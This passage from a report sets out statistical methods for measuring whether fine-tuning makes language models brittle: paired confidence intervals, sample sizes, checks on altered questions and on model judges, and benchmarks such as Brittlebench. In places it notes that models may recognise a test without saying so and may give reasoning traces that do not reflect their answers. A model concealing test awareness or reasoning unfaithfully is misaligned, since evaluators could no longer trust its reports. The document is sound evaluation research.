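Identical prompts can still favour one model, since a base model may not follow instructions that suit a fine-tuned one. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to score every model's output in the same way, but to adapt the prompt if they want to know the best a model can do. A before-and-after comparison can report results with both a shared prompt and the best prompt for each model, provided that the researchers choose those prompts using questions outside the test.

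### From raw counts to a verdict

In this invented example, a developer tests a model on 1,000 questions before and after reinforcement learning. Each question has a clean version and a version with a misleading clause that doesn't change the correct answer.

| | Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean questions right | 600 | 720 | +12.0 (9.2 to 14.8) |
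| Altered questions right | 520 | 530 | +1.0 (−1.8 to 3.8) |
| Gap | 80 | 190 | +11.0 (7.9 to 14.1) |

Headline accuracy rose by 12 points, but accuracy on the altered questions barely moved, so the gap grew from 8 points to 19.

To calculate the interval for the gap, the developer gives each question a score, *d*, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

*d* = (clean − altered, after training) − (clean − altered, before training)

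If the starting model solved both versions of a question and the fine-tuned model solved only the clean one, *d* is (1 − 0) − (1 − 1) = 1. The 1,000 questions have these scores:

| *d* | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10 | 150 | 785 | 50 | 5 |

The average is (20 + 150 − 50 − 10) ÷ 1,000 = 0.11, or 11 points. The average of *d*² is 0.26, so the variance is 0.26 − 0.11², or about 0.248. The standard error is √(0.248 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, from 7.9 to 14.1 points.

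This calculation accounts for both models having answered the same questions. If the developer treated the four accuracy scores as independent, the margin would be 6.0 points instead of 3.1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for comparing two models and for choosing the number of questions in a test, and treats the questions as a sample from a larger population.

The fine-tuned model's higher accuracy explains little of the wider gap. The starting model lost 13% of its accuracy when the questions were altered. If the fine-tuned model had lost the same share, its gap would have been 9.6 points, an increase of 1.6 points instead of 11.

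The developer then sorts the responses to the clean questions:

| Response | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the trace agrees | 564 | 612 |
| Right, but the trace reaches another answer | 28 | 98 |
| Right, with no trace | 8 | 10 |
| Wrong | 340 | 255 |
| Refused | 10 | 5 |
| Truncated, with no answer | 50 | 20 |

The share of responses that are both correct and consistent rose by 4.8 points, much less than the 12-point gain in accuracy. The fine-tuned model also had 30 fewer truncated responses. If all 30 became correct answers, they would account for a quarter of the accuracy gain, and a higher token limit might have helped the starting model just as much.

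Finally, the developer takes 400 traces from each model, cuts each trace in half, and asks the model for an answer. The answer changes in 160 cases (40%) before training and 96 (24%) after. Even if we treat the two samples as independent, the margin of error on this 16-point drop is only about 6 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

The fine-tuned model is better than before at clean questions and about as good at altered ones, so the gap between the two has widened. There is no sign of an absolute loss on altered questions, although the interval allows for one of up to 1.8 points. The traces are a worse guide to the answers, and the answers seem to depend on them less. A developer could reasonably release this model for work where the questions are clean and only the final answer matters, but it would be a poor choice for someone who checks answers by reading the traces.

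These intervals describe one trained model, which is enough to decide whether to release it, but a claim about the training method needs more training runs. If two further seeds widened the gap by 6 and 13 points, the average over the three runs would be 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 19. The interval is this wide because, with three runs, the standard error is multiplied by 4.30 instead of 1.96.

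### How many questions are enough?

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To compare a model's accuracy before and after training on the same questions with 80% power, the number of questions needed is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*c* − δ²) ÷ δ²

Here δ is the difference in accuracy and *c* is the share of questions whose outcome changes in either direction. If 20% of questions change outcome and the difference is 5 points, then 12.5% go from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.1975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 620 questions. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 150.

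One year's AIME has 30 questions, so if results change on 20% of them, six questions are affected. Even if five of those six change in the same direction, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time. Reaching 620 questions would take 21 years of AIME questions, and a model may well have seen the older ones in training.

The change in the gap is harder to measure because it combines four outcomes for each question. If *d*² averages 0.26, as in the invented example, detecting a 5-point change takes about 810 questions.

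Asking each question several times helps, but only up to a point. If each model makes *k* attempts at each question,

variance of the average difference = (variance between questions + variance within questions ÷ *k*) ÷ *n*

If half of the variance in the 620-question example came from each model's answers to the same question varying between attempts, four attempts per question would reduce the requirement to about 390 questions. No number of attempts would reduce it below 310.

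*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows how these two sources of variation differ in practice. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, one about data tables and the other about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently than each fallacy question, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another.

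NIST also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Claims that fine-tuning makes models brittle are about similar questions in general, so a report needs to support them with the confidence interval for generalized accuracy, which is wider.

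Results on altered versions of the same question are not independent. If each question has five altered versions, the developer should average their results and count them as one question.

### Checking the altered questions

If a perturbation test makes a question faulty by altering it, a wrong answer can look like a weakness in the model. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts an alteration only if it leaves the right answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to find that answer. A language model judged 100 examples for each combination of benchmark and alteration. For the riskiest alterations, such as typos and deleted words, three experts also labelled 35 examples per combination. Overall, 99.8% of the judged questions kept all the crucial information.

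A small sample can miss a problem with one alteration. If experts find no faulty questions among 35, the true rate could still be about 8%. Pooling many combinations gives a more precise average but could hide one that fails often.

Faulty questions affect a before-and-after comparison less than they affect a single score, because both models receive them, but the errors don't cancel completely. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the altered questions, a model that would solve 60% of them loses 3 points and one that would solve 72% loses 3.6, which changes the difference between the models by 0.6 points.

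How to check an altered question depends on what was changed. When the numbers change, a program can recalculate the answer and confirm that the arithmetic hasn't become harder. When a question is reworded, a person should check that every quantity and condition is still there. The effect of a misleading clause should be compared with that of a harmless clause of similar length. For a question that should be unanswerable, the checker should find two different answers that both fit the remaining information.

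Paraphrased questions need another check, because a language model may make a question easier when it rewrites it. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases written by GPT-4o did little harm and sometimes raised the accuracy of open-weight models. They suggest the rewriting may have standardised the language. A test using only such paraphrases could make a model look more robust than it is.

### Checking the judge

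Consistency tests usually rely on a language model as judge. The International Network recommends comparing the judge with people on a representative sample, and suggests that evaluators consider several judges and a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, this method uses the human sample to correct the judge's overall rate:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses + (human rate − judge's rate) on the sample

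If the judge flags 15% of all traces as inconsistent, but flags 16% of a random sample in which people find 12%, subtracting the 4-point difference gives a corrected rate of 11%. The confidence interval should also account for the uncertainty in the human sample.

The researchers need a separate human-labeled sample of each model's responses, because fine-tuning may change how often the judge makes mistakes. If longer traces raised the judge's rate of false alarms from 2% to 7%, consistency would appear to fall by about 5 points even if nothing else had changed. The labelers shouldn't know which model wrote each response.

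Tu and colleagues recommend testing the judge's robustness by changing the wording and format of its prompt and reporting how much the scores change. They prefer a program to a judge wherever a program can check the answer. A program can check the final number in a mathematics problem, but usually can't check whether a trace written in ordinary language supports that number.

### Keeping the tests out of training

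In Zhao and colleagues' training with hints, the false captions had the same form as those in the test, so the results couldn't show whether the model would resist other kinds of misleading text. Evaluators should therefore keep at least one whole type of alteration out of training and report its results separately from those for the types used in training.

Researchers should divide the original questions between the training and test sets before creating altered versions. Otherwise, one version of a question could end up in the training set and another in the test set, and the model could reproduce a memorized answer.

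Evaluators can also overfit a test without training on it, by repeatedly adjusting prompts until the score improves. The International Network suggests three separate sets of questions: two to five questions for exploration, typically 70–80% of the total for adjusting the set-up, and 20–30% for the final result. With 1,000 questions, that split would leave only 200 to 300 for the final result, too few to detect a 5-point change under the assumptions above. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large set of questions needs a smaller share for adjustment.

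If a developer tests ten checkpoints and publishes the one with the smallest gap between its scores on the original and altered questions, that small gap is partly due to luck. Testing the chosen checkpoint on a new set of altered questions would give a fairer estimate. Putting new random numbers into a question template is an easy way to make such a set, although a developer could still train on the template.

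Secret test questions offer stronger protection against memorised answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes AITE, a NIST programme that withholds its test data from models before evaluation and will focus first on large vision-language models. Such a test reveals a loss from fine-tuning only if the developer also submits the model as it was before fine-tuning.

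The judge needs similar protection. If one judge's verdicts supply the reward, another judge or a group of people should score the final test.

### Existing proposals

*Brittlebench* is the most practical of the proposals for measuring robustness because it automatically alters existing benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues applied it to eight benchmarks, with changes such as typos, extra punctuation around the prompt, added personas and paraphrases. Accuracy fell by as much as 21% on average, and the drop depended on the model and the alteration. On average across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level change lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, while the worst padding lowered it by 1.9 points for Claude and 21.6 points for Llama.

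These figures use the worst result within each group of alterations, which exaggerates the typical loss because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be low partly by chance. Even so, a single alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, so someone choosing a model on a clean benchmark could easily choose a different one after a change in formatting.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score. They split the variation in a model's results into a part that comes from some questions being harder than others, *V*(item), and a part that comes from the same question being right in one version and wrong in another, *V*(prompt):

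brittleness = *V*(prompt) ÷ (*V*(item) + *V*(prompt))

Two models with the same average accuracy of 50% can have different brittleness scores. A model that solves every version of half the questions and no version of the rest scores 0, while one that solves half the versions of every question scores 1. Brittleness was around 0.5 for most of the open-weight models and above 0.25 for the commercial ones.

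Because brittleness is a ratio, it can mislead when comparing a model before and after training. If training reduced *V*(item) from 0.15 to 0.05 and left *V*(prompt) at 0.05, brittleness would rise from 25% to 50%, even though the model's answers were no more sensitive to the prompt. A report should therefore include *V*(prompt) itself. Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so their *V*(prompt) also includes any random variation between attempts. Asking the unaltered question several times would show how much of *V*(prompt) is random.

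*Brittlebench* mostly tested direct answers, since the multiple-choice prompts asked for a letter. In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning in writing reduced the average loss only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The paper doesn't compare a fine-tuned model with its starting model, but researchers could use the same software to do so.

An alteration tested at only one strength may be too mild to reveal a weakness or so severe that every model fails. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) therefore uses five levels for each of seven types of alteration. Six types, including noise, irrelevant context and conflicting instructions, leave the correct answer unchanged. Conflicting instructions, for example, range from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator command. The seventh type makes the question unanswerable, and its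 five levels are different kinds of unanswerable question, such as one with missing information or an impossible premise.

Golsefid measures how severe each alteration is instead of using the level requested from the generator. If a question meant for level 3 has changed only enough for level 2, it counts as level 2. For most types of alteration, severity is the share of the text that changed, which is easy to reproduce but may not match how hard the question has become.

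The main summary is the Collapse Point, the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its clean accuracy. All four models that Golsefid tested reached it under conflicting instructions. They also did poorly on questions with an impossible premise, usually calculating an answer anyway.

A study of fine-tuning would need to use the Collapse Point carefully, because the threshold rises with clean accuracy. In the invented example, the threshold is 48% for the starting model and 57.6% for the fine-tuned one. The starting model scores 52% on the altered questions and stays above its threshold, while the fine-tuned model scores 53% and falls below its own. The measure would correctly show a larger relative loss, but a reader might mistake it for an absolute one. The ladders also produced 4,473 tests from only 100 original problems, so the results give much more information about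 those problems than about new ones.

Tu and colleagues' September 2025 protocol comes closest to the comparison needed here because they designed it for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They give the starting and trained models the same number of attempts, use at least three seeds with 95% intervals, and check for contamination. Their own results come from re-testing published models, so differences between seeds reflect variation in testing, not in training.

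Their proposed reward covers accuracy, grounding (whether evidence supports the answer) and suitable refusal. They would begin training with accuracy alone, add grounding midway, and introduce refusal once accuracy stops improving or the model becomes overconfident. They also track calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They sort answers into ten groups by confidence and calculate

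expected calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a model's confidence were 90% on every answer and 60% of its answers were right, its calibration error would be 0.30. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a related model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces had almost the same accuracy on the factual questions that both attempted, but their calibration errors were 0.591 and 0.640, respectively.

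The five reporting practices in the protocol don't include paired altered questions or a test of causal dependence. Tu and colleagues recommend measures that require a valid trace as well as a right answer, but they warn that even a valid trace may not reflect the model's computation. A report that combined their controls with one of the other two proposals would cover accuracy, robustness and refusals, but it would still need separate tests of faithfulness.

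### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidelines on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says the draft mentions robustness and sensitivity to prompts, but concentrates on capabilities and presents the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

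The Princeton researchers urged NIST to include repeated runs and systematic perturbation in the basic evaluation protocol. In their study of 14 models, with five runs per task, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability improved only marginally. The study tested AI agents and compared separate releases, so it supports measuring accuracy and reliability separately but doesn't show how fine-tuning affects either.

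NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced an initial list of agreed practices in February, and the Network published fuller guidance in July. That guidance covers several steps of the protocol, advising evaluators to calculate how many questions they need, make repeated attempts, report uncertainty, keep full logs and look for unintended refusals. The Network also warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so, which is the kind of disclosure problem that cue tests detect.

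But the guidance doesn't call for altered versions of questions, a comparison with the starting model, or any test of faithfulness, partly because it is mostly limited to capability tests and excludes the interpretation of results. An evaluator could follow it carefully and still report only the 12-point gain in the invented example.

Broader rules leave the choice of measures to the evaluator. According to the Network, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show that their results are reproducible and hold outside the test. Testing models on altered questions is one way to provide such evidence. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework that organisations can adapt to their own applications to assess the real-world effects of AI systems.

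### Cost and a minimum version

Altering the questions takes little compute compared with generating the responses. Romanou and colleagues estimate that their tests of open-weight models took about 300 GPU-hours, at 5 to 15 minutes per run. A reasoning model would take longer because it writes a trace before each answer. Tu and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours in total, on a different type of chip. Neither figure includes repeating the training, which can take much more compute because three seeds require three full training runs.

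The table compares a thorough study with a version that a small team could manage.

| | Full version | Minimum version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Starting model, plus three checkpoints from each of three runs | Starting model and final model |
| Original questions | 800 | 800 |
| Altered versions of each | 3 | 1 |
| Attempts at each version | 4 | 1 |
| **Responses** | **128,000** | **3,200** |
| Traces cut short, per model | All | 200 |
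| Responses checked by people, per model | 300 | 100 |

The minimum version keeps the original questions because their number determines how small a change the test can detect. Most of its savings come from using fewer checkpoints, attempts and alterations. The team should choose the alteration closest to what its users will encounter, such as irrelevant details for a model that reads customers' emails. It should also have people check about 100 of the altered questions.

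Cutting short 200 traces per model would detect only a large fall in causal dependence, about 13 points in the invented example. But the test takes little compute, because the model has already written the traces and only needs to add a short answer to each. A program can count most missing traces, refusals and truncated outputs with almost no compute.

If a model was fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, it is also worth adding 100 unanswerable questions, which means collecting another 200 responses. That is enough to detect a drop in refusals as large as the one *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* reports for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 30% to 8%.

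If the team has the resources for more work, a second and third training run would provide more evidence about the training method than extra attempts at the same questions. To decide whether to release this particular model, the team would learn more from testing another type of alteration.
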